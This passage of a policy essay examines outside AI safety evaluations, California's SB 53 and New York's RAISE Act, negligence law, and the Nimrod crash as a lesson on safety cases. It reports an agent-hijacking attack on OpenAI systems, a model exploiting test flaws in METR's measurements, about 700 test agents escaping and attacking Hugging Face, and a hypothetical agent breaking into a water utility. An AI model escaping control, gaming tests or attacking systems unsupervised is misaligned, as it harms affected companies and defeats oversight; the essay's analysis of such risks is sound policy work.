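The sample may also be unrepresentative. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes arrangements in which the company reviewed and possibly redacted evaluators' work before they could publish it, or wrote its own summary of the main findings. The public reports will therefore omit some faults that developers fixed quietly before release and some that they left unfixed, and it is hard to tell which group is larger.

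The lack of a record is still some evidence that a developer has not fixed a serious fault, because a company that has fixed one will sometimes want the credit. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer has fixed a fault or not, and that developers document 30% of their fixes. Finding no record should lower the observer's estimate that the developer fixed it from 50% to about 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). That change is too small to justify accusing a particular company of inaction. Developers should take the same care when they argue that a model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of leading AI companies, lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in such arguments.

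### When a company documents a change

Even when a developer documents a change after an outside evaluation, the evaluation may not have caused it. The company's engineers may have already known about the fault, or they may have planned the change for another reason and credited the evaluator out of courtesy.

One case is fairly convincing evidence that a developer acted on an outside evaluation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got past the protections of OpenAI's systems by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacks an AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI is very unlikely to have already planned the same fix for that day. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI's work with improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK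 AI Security Institute, a partner in that work, also points to the companies' accounts of finding and repairing faults together. All of these organisations benefit if the partnership looks useful, so the speed of OpenAI's fix is better evidence than their descriptions.

Most changes take longer, so their timing is weaker evidence that the report caused them. An evaluator could measure its influence with an experiment. Suppose it finds 40 minor faults, reports 20 at random and holds back the other 20 for two months. If the developer fixes 16 of the reported faults and five of the unreported ones in that time, about 11 of the 16 fixes happened because of the reports. Evaluators shouldn't withhold a fault that could get someone killed, but most find plenty of less serious ones.

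A fix may not work even when a finding clearly caused it. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. The 25 documented responses therefore do not establish that developers removed 25 hazards.

### What developers say they do with findings

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* that it invites outside testers to validate its safety claims, guard against blind spots and make its work more transparent. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its member companies first test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can help at both stages by checking the companies' own tests, for instance by repeating a result that fell just below a threshold.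 They can also apply their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, or supply expertise that the companies lack, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

According to the Forum, attacks by outsiders can inform decisions about whether a model needs more safeguards or is too risky to deploy in a certain way, but a developer can read the findings and change nothing. The Forum adds that outside assessments complement internal safety processes but do not replace them, and it describes current practice without prescribing standards. Its most promising idea for this problem is what it calls a holistic review, in which outsiders examine how the developer reasoned from its test results to its decision to deploy. These reviewers can ask what the developer did about a bad result.

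OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mostly about whether findings are correct. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim they are testing, how they set up the model and how much computation they allowed it, and to check for known sources of error. OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and, where they need it, access to the models' written reasoning.

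The playbook's examples show that evaluations can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task an AI model can complete, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could manage tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours when reviewers discarded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave models ten times as much text to work with in a cyberattack exercise, their performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. Such errors can lead a developer to restrict a model needlessly or to release one that is more dangerous than it looks.

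A flawed test is a good reason for a developer not to act on a finding, but it is also an obvious excuse for a company that doesn't want to delay a launch. The playbook would help outsiders judge whether an evaluator's result is valid, but it has no step in which OpenAI publishes its response or the result of a retest.

### How much the response rate matters

The benefit of outside evaluation depends on the response rate, so it is equally uncertain. Suppose evaluators find 80% of the faults they look for and 75% of fixes work. If developers acted on every finding, they would remove 60% of the faults evaluators looked for. The next table applies the same assumptions to several response rates compatible with the Belfer study.

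| If developers document this share of their actions | they act on this share of findings | and remove this share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 8% |
| 50% | 28% | 17% |
| 25% | 56% | 34% |
| 14% | 100% | 60% |

Outside evaluation might remove one fault in 12 or three in five, and we can't tell from the public record which is right. If developers would have made half of these fixes anyway, the evaluators' contribution is half the figure in the last column.

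The table also counts every finding equally, however dangerous it is. Suppose ten of 100 findings carry 80% of the total risk and the other 90 share the rest equally. A developer that acts on 14 findings, including the worst ten, addresses about 81% of the risk, while one that acts on 14 easy, minor findings addresses about 3%. Both have a response rate of 14%. The researchers' significant-risk criteria remove the most trivial findings, but a simple count still cannot distinguish these two developers. A list of the 154 findings, ranked by severity, would be more useful than the percentage.

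### Who runs and pays for the evaluations

Most evaluations that developers cite are their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so were external, roughly two per system card, and the same few evaluators appear repeatedly across developers.

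Outside evaluators get their money from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and this funding is more concentrated than chance would explain. Some evaluators receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate. These findings cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, which is little. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described their context. Only three gave any information about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and none gave a full account.

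Who funds an evaluation could affect whether faults are found, reported and fixed. An evaluator that needs another contract from the developer has a reason to look less hard or word its findings gently, but it may also have better access to the model and know the engineers who can fix the faults. An academic with no ties to the company can publish anything but may get no reply from it. It isn't obvious which arrangement removes more faults. Someone could find out by combining the two data sets and comparing how often developers respond to evaluators they fund with how often they respond to everyone else.

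Besides their financial influence, developers largely control what outsiders test, what becomes public and how people interpret the results, because they hold the data, the logs and the access to the model (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether internal safeguards are good enough. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators. More evaluations will produce more findings, but they will not by themselves raise the share that developers act on.

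### Tracing a finding to a fix

The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, offers a useful model. It publishes a status for each safety recommendation, showing whether the recipient's response was acceptable, so anyone can look up who refused to make a change. The law also requires the transportation secretary to reply to the Board's recommendations within 90 days.

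AI developers already do something similar for ordinary software flaws. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, checks whether the flaw is real and how severe it is, and sends the person who reported it updates when there is news. Both sides keep the details confidential while OpenAI works on a fix. A developer could treat findings about dangerous model behaviour the same way and publish an entry for each one. An entry might look like this invented example:

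| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | On 3 March an outside tester reports that version 4.1 gave harmful help with malware in 12 of 40 attempts |
| Decision | On 6 March the head of safeguards accepts the finding, rates it high risk and postpones a wider release |
| Fix | On 20 March engineers add a filter to version 4.1 |
| Retest | On 2 April the same tester succeeds in 1 of 40 attempts with the old attacks and 9 of 40 with new ones |
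| Status | Open |

The retest is the most informative line because it includes new attacks, which still succeed 22.5% of the time. If the developer had repeated only the old attacks, it could have announced that the success rate had fallen from 30% to 2.5% and treated the problem as solved.

The decision line needs a name, a date and a reason, especially when the developer rejects the finding. If the developer explains why it thinks the test was flawed, the evaluator can answer the objection or run a better test. The date shows whether the developer decided while the finding could still have delayed the launch or only afterward.

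An entry should also expire. Staufer and colleagues recommend that evaluators state in advance whether they will repeat the test and what would make its result obsolete, such as substantial further training, a change to the system's components or a new use. In the example, the developer would have to reopen even a closed case when it released version 4.2, because a filter that works on one model may fail on its successor.

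The developer can withhold the technical details until the fix is in place. For a model with public weights, the accurate entry under "fix" is often "repaired in the next version only".

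## Laws that require published safety documents

Some state laws now require AI developers to publish safety documents, though developers can usually choose whether to publish how they handled an outside finding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares much of the wording. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that also requires developers to undergo audits.

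The California and New York laws deal with "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision; or escape the control of its developer or user. Adam Raine's death and the stalking of Jane Doe fall outside this definition. Most of the duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models.

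### What each duty could change

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and secures its model weights. The bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that no other California law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release either. A developer could therefore comply by accurately describing a weak approach. Publication lowers risk only if a researcher, journalist, customer or legislator notices the weakness and gets the developer to fix it, and SB 53 gives readers no power to require a fix.

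The duty to follow the framework reduces risk more directly. If a developer promises to filter requests for malware and then runs the filter, it has a preventive control. But enforcing a promise can't achieve more than the promise itself. A developer that says it may "consider" pausing can comply by considering a pause and then continuing.

A developer must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Incident reporting is a detective control, and SB 53 gives the only office that must review the reports no power to order a fix and no duty to warn other companies. The public cannot get the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and legislators may receive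 redacted copies.

Whistleblower protection helps when an employee knows of a danger that managers are hiding or ignoring. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing an employee who reports a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to deal with it. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These rules cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees, such as a software engineer who finds a disabled filter, would have to rely on the state's older, general whistleblower law. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

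The most practical provision, though less well known, requires a large developer to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and to tell the employee every month what it has done in response. Outside evaluators have no similar right.

| Duty | Who must act for it to lower risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | An outsider who spots a gap and can press the developer to close it | Describe the approach to ten topics | Describe "in detail" the handling of the same ten |
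| Follow the framework | The developer's own managers and engineers | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Report critical incidents | An official who can warn others or secure a fix | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred |
| Protect whistleblowers | An employee, then a manager or the attorney general | Covers employees who handle critical risks | No provision in the act |

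### The first year under SB 53

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over about two and a half days. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets. California nevertheless said the attack fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

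The state's reading is plausible. Three of the four kinds of critical incident in SB 53 require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception. The law leaves out most near misses, even though people can learn about a hazard from a near miss before it causes harm.

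The public learned about this attack by other routes, starting with OpenAI's own announcement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then opened an investigation, issued a subpoena and in November sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to his complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation of the unfair competition law. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, but it covers a much narrower set of facts.

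The duty to follow a framework has also led to a dispute, which Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework and promised in it to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, with safeguards for each tier. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI assessed both models under an older framework and says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53.

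The missing tiers could be a clerical lapse or a missing control, depending on the category. For cyberattacks, OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating in its older framework, so it presumably applied the matching safeguards, and the missing tier may have changed nothing. The older framework has no category for loss of control, so the missing tier there may mean that nobody decided which safeguards the model needed, only weeks after OpenAI's agents had escaped.

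In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California should implement SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The report treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then verify what the developers say. The report calls the law a critical first step and concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and must ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack is a good example of why the government needs this information.

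It is harder to tell whether SB 53 has prevented any harm. Developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but these are confidential, and the first official summary of incidents is not due until 2027. Even OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 18 November the state published recommendations for doing so, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They include baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, which would let officials act on an alarming report.

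### Who can sue over a breach

Victims can't collect the fines under either law. In California, only the attorney general can sue for them. SB 53 doesn't address whether someone harmed by a model can sue for damages over a breach, and California courts seldom find such a right in a statute unless the legislature intended one. New York's law expressly creates no private right of action. California whistleblowers can, however, sue over retaliation.

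Both laws preserve existing remedies, so a victim can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the breach as evidence. New York's law also allows developers to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. In misuse cases, they will presumably argue that the criminal was responsible.

### What a breach proves

Negligence per se means proving carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a statute. The victim then doesn't have to show what a reasonable developer would have done. Section 14 of the Restatement allows this if the statute is designed to prevent the type of accident that happened, the victim belongs to the class of people it protects, and the defendant has no excuse. The sheep owner in *Gorris* failed the first condition. California applies similar conditions, but it only presumes negligence, and defendants can rebut the presumption by showing that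 they did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

A developer accused of breaking SB 53 would point out that the legislature's stated intent was "to create more transparency", and argue that a law meant to inform officials and the public aims at most indirectly to prevent accidents. The victim would cite the legislature's findings, which mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The victim has the better argument when the developer failed to follow its framework, because running a safeguard informs nobody and can only be meant to prevent harm. Victims in New York face another obstacle because some courts don't let claimants use negligence per se where the legislature has ruled out private suits.

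A victim can satisfy both conditions of section 14 and still lose, as New York's highest court showed in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926). Shyne, a chiropractor, offered to diagnose and treat disease without a licence to practise medicine, which was a crime. After nine treatments, his patient Brown was paralysed. The trial judge told the jurors that they could infer negligence from the missing licence, and they awarded her $10,000. The Court of Appeals reversed and ordered a new trial. The licensing law was meant to protect patients like Brown from injury by bad treatment. But the danger the legislature had in mind was lack of skill, so Brown had to prove that Shyne had treated her with less skill or care than a qualified practitioner would have used. If he had treated her competently, having a licence would not have prevented her injury.

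One judge dissented, arguing that breaking the licensing law was at least some evidence of negligence. This was reasonable, since unlicensed practitioners are probably less skilled on average. New York's legislature later sided with him on unlicensed medicine, and practising without authorisation now counts as initial evidence of negligence that the defendant has to answer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such rule for missing documents.

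Failing to provide a document can itself be careless if someone would have read it and acted on it, as with the label on a bottle of pills or a surgeon's allergy chart. A safety framework on a company's website is usually different, because its readers can't do much to protect themselves.

Complying with a statute doesn't prove due care either. Under section 16 of the Restatement, compliance is evidence in the defendant's favour, but a jury may still find that a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Compliance should count for more when the statute demands more. Publishing the framework required by SB 53 should therefore help a developer less than installing the number of fire exits required by the building code helps a builder, because engineers set the building standard with fires in mind, while the developer chose the contents of its framework itself.

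### A late report and a broken promise

Suppose a developer releases an AI model on 1 March. SB 53 requires it to publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, no later than the release. On 10 March, an agent running on the model, acting without human supervision, breaks into a water company's control system and wrecks $8 million worth of pumps. The developer publishes the report on 22 March. The water company sues and bases its claim on the missed deadline.

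The attorney general could seek a fine, but the water company has a weak case. The developer will argue that the law is aimed at disasters costing at least $1 billion, 125 times the damage here. The water company can reply that a small autonomous cyberattack is the same type of accident as a large one. Even if the judge accepts that, publishing the report on 1 March would not have stopped the agent from wrecking the pumps.

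The water company could also argue that a law-abiding developer would not have released the model until after 10 March, but as with the skipped biology evaluation, that is only a coincidence of timing. Brown could have made the same argument, because Shyne would not have treated her if he had obeyed the law, but the court still required her to prove that the treatment was poor.

The deadline would matter more if the report contained a warning that the water company would have acted on. If the developer's tests had shown that the model could take over a certain brand of pump controller, and the company's security staff would have disconnected theirs within a week of reading about it, the delay would have prevented them from protecting the pumps. But SB 53 requires only summaries, so even a report published on time might have left that detail out.

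Now suppose the report was on time but the developer broke a different rule. The developer had promised in its framework that software would monitor agents' outgoing traffic and cut off any agent that probed other companies' networks. In February a manager switched the monitor off because it slowed customers' work. In March the agent probed the water company's network for six hours before breaking in.

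The developer has again violated SB 53, this time by not following its own framework. This violation has a real connection to the harm, because the monitor exists to stop cyberattacks and such monitors generally reduce them. Experts can replay the six hours of traffic to test whether this monitor would have stopped this attack. If it catches the agent in 45 of 50 replays, and the cut-off then works 80% of the time, the chance that it would have saved the pumps is 72% (0.9 × 0.8). If it catches the agent in only 20 of 50, the chance falls to 32%, and the water company loses even though the developer broke a public promise.

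The water company may not need negligence per se, because in an ordinary negligence claim the framework helps show that the developer knew about the hazard, had a precaution available and thought it worth taking. The framework is not conclusive evidence, because courts generally don't treat a company's own rules as the legal standard, and a company may promise more than reasonable care requires.

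A rival that never promised to monitor its agents would not have violated SB 53 by leaving them unmonitored, so only the developer that made the better promise and broke it is fined. Section 16 partly corrects this because, if the rival's agent wrecks the pumps, the jury can still find that a reasonable developer would have had a monitor. The first developer's framework is evidence that one was feasible.

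### How much the frameworks promise

The law enforces whatever developers promise, so it matters how much they promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies for the nonprofit SaferAI. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on every criterion and gave the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score, so that others can check their judgments.

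Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score among the 12 on every criterion would get 54%, so much of the shortfall is in commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
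| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown hazards. Many commitments to drastic steps, such as a pause, contain phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". It is almost impossible to prove that a company broke such a commitment, which limits how the attorney general can enforce SB 53.

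A high score would still not show that a company's models were less dangerous, because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written. They caution that written commitments may not match practice. In a study like this, OpenAI's promise to assign risk tiers would count in its favour even if it never assigned one.

A weighted average can also hide a critical gap. If the four areas counted equally, a company with perfect marks for identifying, analysing and governing risks would score 75% even if it had no safeguards to stop an attack.

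Nobody has shown that these criteria predict harm from AI either. They are sensibly borrowed from industries that learned from decades of accidents, but 12 companies with few serious incidents are too small a sample to show whether higher scores are associated with less harm. Incident counts might also mislead, because a company that looks harder for problems will report more of them.

### The case for documents and the case against

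Documents can still help lower risk. A developer writes its framework before it knows which release it will want to rush, and a manager who later wants to skip a safeguard has to break a public promise. SB 53 lets a developer weaken the promise first but requires it to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. This requirement addresses a real problem, since Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks had become weaker without a clear explanation.

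Public documents also let outsiders find gaps. The Midas Project could notice the missing tiers only because OpenAI had publicly promised them, and a comparison of 12 frameworks was possible only because the frameworks were public. The documents also supply evidence. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under SB 53 must keep the full version for five years, and a court may be able to obtain it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

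These benefits depend on someone checking compliance. SB 53 provides no systematic way to do that, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

A more basic objection is that writing the documents takes time from the work they describe. The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish what organisations do in the name of safety from what keeps people safe, and activity done in the name of safety can grow at the expense of work that protects people. Suppose a developer has 20 safety engineers and makes six major releases a year. If the documents for each release occupy three engineers for four weeks, that takes 72 engineer-weeks a year, about 7% of the team's time. The engineers might have spent those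 weeks testing long conversations or repairing a filter.

The complaint that these documents take too many hours to write is fairly weak. SB 53 lets developers put the required information in the system cards they already publish, and the largest developers had safety frameworks before the law required them. A company with $500 million in revenue can also hire people to write the documents.

The documents may also draw attention away from the controls themselves, which is more worrying. A manager who has signed a 60-page framework may feel that the company has dealt with the hazard, and ask fewer questions about whether the filter works. Lawyers also have a reason to replace "we will shut the agent down within an hour" with "we will take appropriate steps", which engineers can't use as an instruction. A specific promise can help a victim win a negligence case, as it helped the water company,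 and such a case can cost far more than the fines. The fines are probably too small to explain much of the vague wording, since $1 million is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company covered.

Documents are most likely to displace safety work when staff write them after the decision to release a model. SB 53 allows this, because a developer may publish its risk summaries on the day of the release, when that decision has already been made. By contrast, engineers need a framework that specifies which test result would stop a release before they can decide. A company's drafts and emails would show whether its documents informed the decision. If the people approving the launch received the risk assessment a month beforehand and then postponed the launch or added a safeguard, the assessment had some effect on the release. If the first draft is dated after the approval, the engineers'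 time would have been better spent on testing.

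## The Nimrod air crash: a safety case that missed the fatal hazard

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It demands more than the documents that SB 53 requires, because an accurate description of a weak approach isn't enough. British rules have required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002, and the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane in service since 1969, had one by 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had listed the fire hazard and rated it "Tolerable".

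The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a competent one would have prevented the crash.

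### Fuel beside a hot pipe

Haddon-Cave had no doubt that a hot-air duct lit the fire. The duct ran through a compartment low in the fuselage, close to the fuel system, and its surface could reach 400 degrees. The crew could not get into the compartment, which had no fire suppression system.

The source of the fuel is less certain, because enemy forces nearby cut short the work at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. XV230 had just refuelled in the air, and Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed. It would have escaped through a valve ahead of the compartment, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in through the joints. He thought a leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source. If the fuel did overflow, nothing on the aircraft broke, because the valve and the duct both worked as designed.

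The manufacturers had introduced the hazard in stages over about 20 years. They fitted the hot duct in about 1969, extended it in about 1979 to supply extra air conditioning, and made the refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. BAE Systems, which inherited these designs, later wrote most of the safety case.

### What the safety case got wrong

BAE Systems worked on the first two phases from 2001 to 2004. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, describes their errors.

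The Nimrod Safety Case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the compartment, but there wasn't one. It assumed the duct was hot only while the engines were starting, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It relied on insulation to keep the duct's surface cooler, but the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. RAF records showed about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 there was one a fortnight. If that estimate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required more than 3,000 Nimrods flying continuously.

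Errors like these multiply. Suppose fuel reaches the compartment on one flight in 10,000, the duct is hot for a fiftieth of each flight, and the suppression system fails one time in ten. Multiplying these invented figures gives one uncontrolled fire in five million flights. If the duct is actually hot throughout the flight and there is no suppression system, the rate is one in 10,000. The two false assumptions make the aircraft look 500 times safer than it is, and asking a crew member or opening a panel could have corrected either one.

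BAE Systems also left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was both. The open entry at least showed that the hazard was unresolved, and further work on it might have saved the aircraft. Instead, the ministry's team rated H73 as tolerable, on a basis Haddon-Cave considered unrealistic.

| Failing | Missing link |
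|---|---|
| Nobody analysed how overflowing fuel could reach the duct, though crews had seen fuel run back along the fuselage | Hazard not examined |
| The authors relied on a suppression system that did not exist | Control assumed |
| The authors relied on insulation that had gaps | Control assumed |
| The authors misstated when the duct was hot and how often couplings leaked | Evidence not checked |
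| QinetiQ approved reports that it had not read | Evidence not checked |
| The ministry's team rated H73 as tolerable without resolving it | Finding not acted on |
| A duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 did not lead anyone to correct the safety case | Finding not acted on |

### Who signed, and who relied on the signature

BAE Systems handed over its work at meetings in 2004. According to the review's summary, the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, and gave the impression that it had finished the task. The ministry had put a relatively junior person in charge, and its team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave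 (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

Extra signatures add no protection when each organisation assumes that another has read the work. If three organisations had checked it independently, each with a 50% chance of spotting the gap, all three would have missed it only one time in eight. Few of the air and ground crews at the Nimrod's base, who depended most on the safety case, knew it existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site.

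BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) apologises and accepts full responsibility for failings in how the company applied its own procedures, but does not address the charge of deliberate concealment. The company also said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*).

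According to Army Technology, George Baber, the officer who led the ministry's project team, told the inquest that the hazard assessment had missed the fault because of mistakes. He also told the review that his superiors had sometimes failed to supervise him. The widows won £15 million in compensation from the ministry, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011). The court martial never took place, and Owen, in *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims*, reports that Baber declined to answer investigators' questions and never faced disciplinary action.

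### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had produced a culture of "paper safety", in which people wrote documents about safety at the expense of making anything safer. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long reports, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the reports followed the process, but seldom whether their conclusions were true.

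The worst of these faults for finding hazards is that the team set out to show that the aircraft was safe. Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it sounds. After 30 years without such a fire, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten years, at the 95% confidence level. The refuelling equipment had been permanent for only about 16 years when the team finished, and after 16 years without a fire the rate could be as high as one every five years or so. The RAF had also begun to fly the Nimrods much harder, in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

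Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, including from a former railway inspector who said auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was actually happening. Haddon-Cave also drew on Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who warned that teams come to see the document as the goal and that elaborate diagrams can make a poor argument look convincing.

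Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would start from the dangers, and making them short, proportionate and easy to understand. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write them instead of industry, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. A single register of risks would support each one. In a statement on the *Nimrod Review* that December, he welcomed that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry later reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

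### Would a sound safety case have prevented the crash?

The safety case was meant to prevent fires like this one, so the scope of the risk is not in doubt, whereas it was in the sheep pens example. The dispute is about but-for causation. Haddon-Cave found that if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care, the fire risks would have been "identified and dealt with" and XV230 would not have been lost. Identifying the risks and dealing with them are separate steps, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

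A careful team would almost certainly have identified the hazard. The hot duct was in plain view, the leaks were in the maintenance records, and fuel had overflowed on earlier flights.

It is less clear that the ministry would have dealt with it. The review's chapter on the ministry, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes years of reorganisation and a target to cut the logistics organisation's costs by 20%. In 1998 a review team had warned that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's safety, and officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave calls the organisational failures a "significant causal factor" in the loss, and says they partly explain but do not excuse Baber's failures.

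But the 1998 warning was about staffing and morale, problems that are easy to postpone. A finding that fuel could run onto a 400-degree duct on any refuelling flight would have been much harder to dismiss, and an officer would have had to accept the risk under his own name. The remedy was also practical. After the crash, the Ministry of Defence stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air and inspected them more closely, and the fleet kept flying missions.

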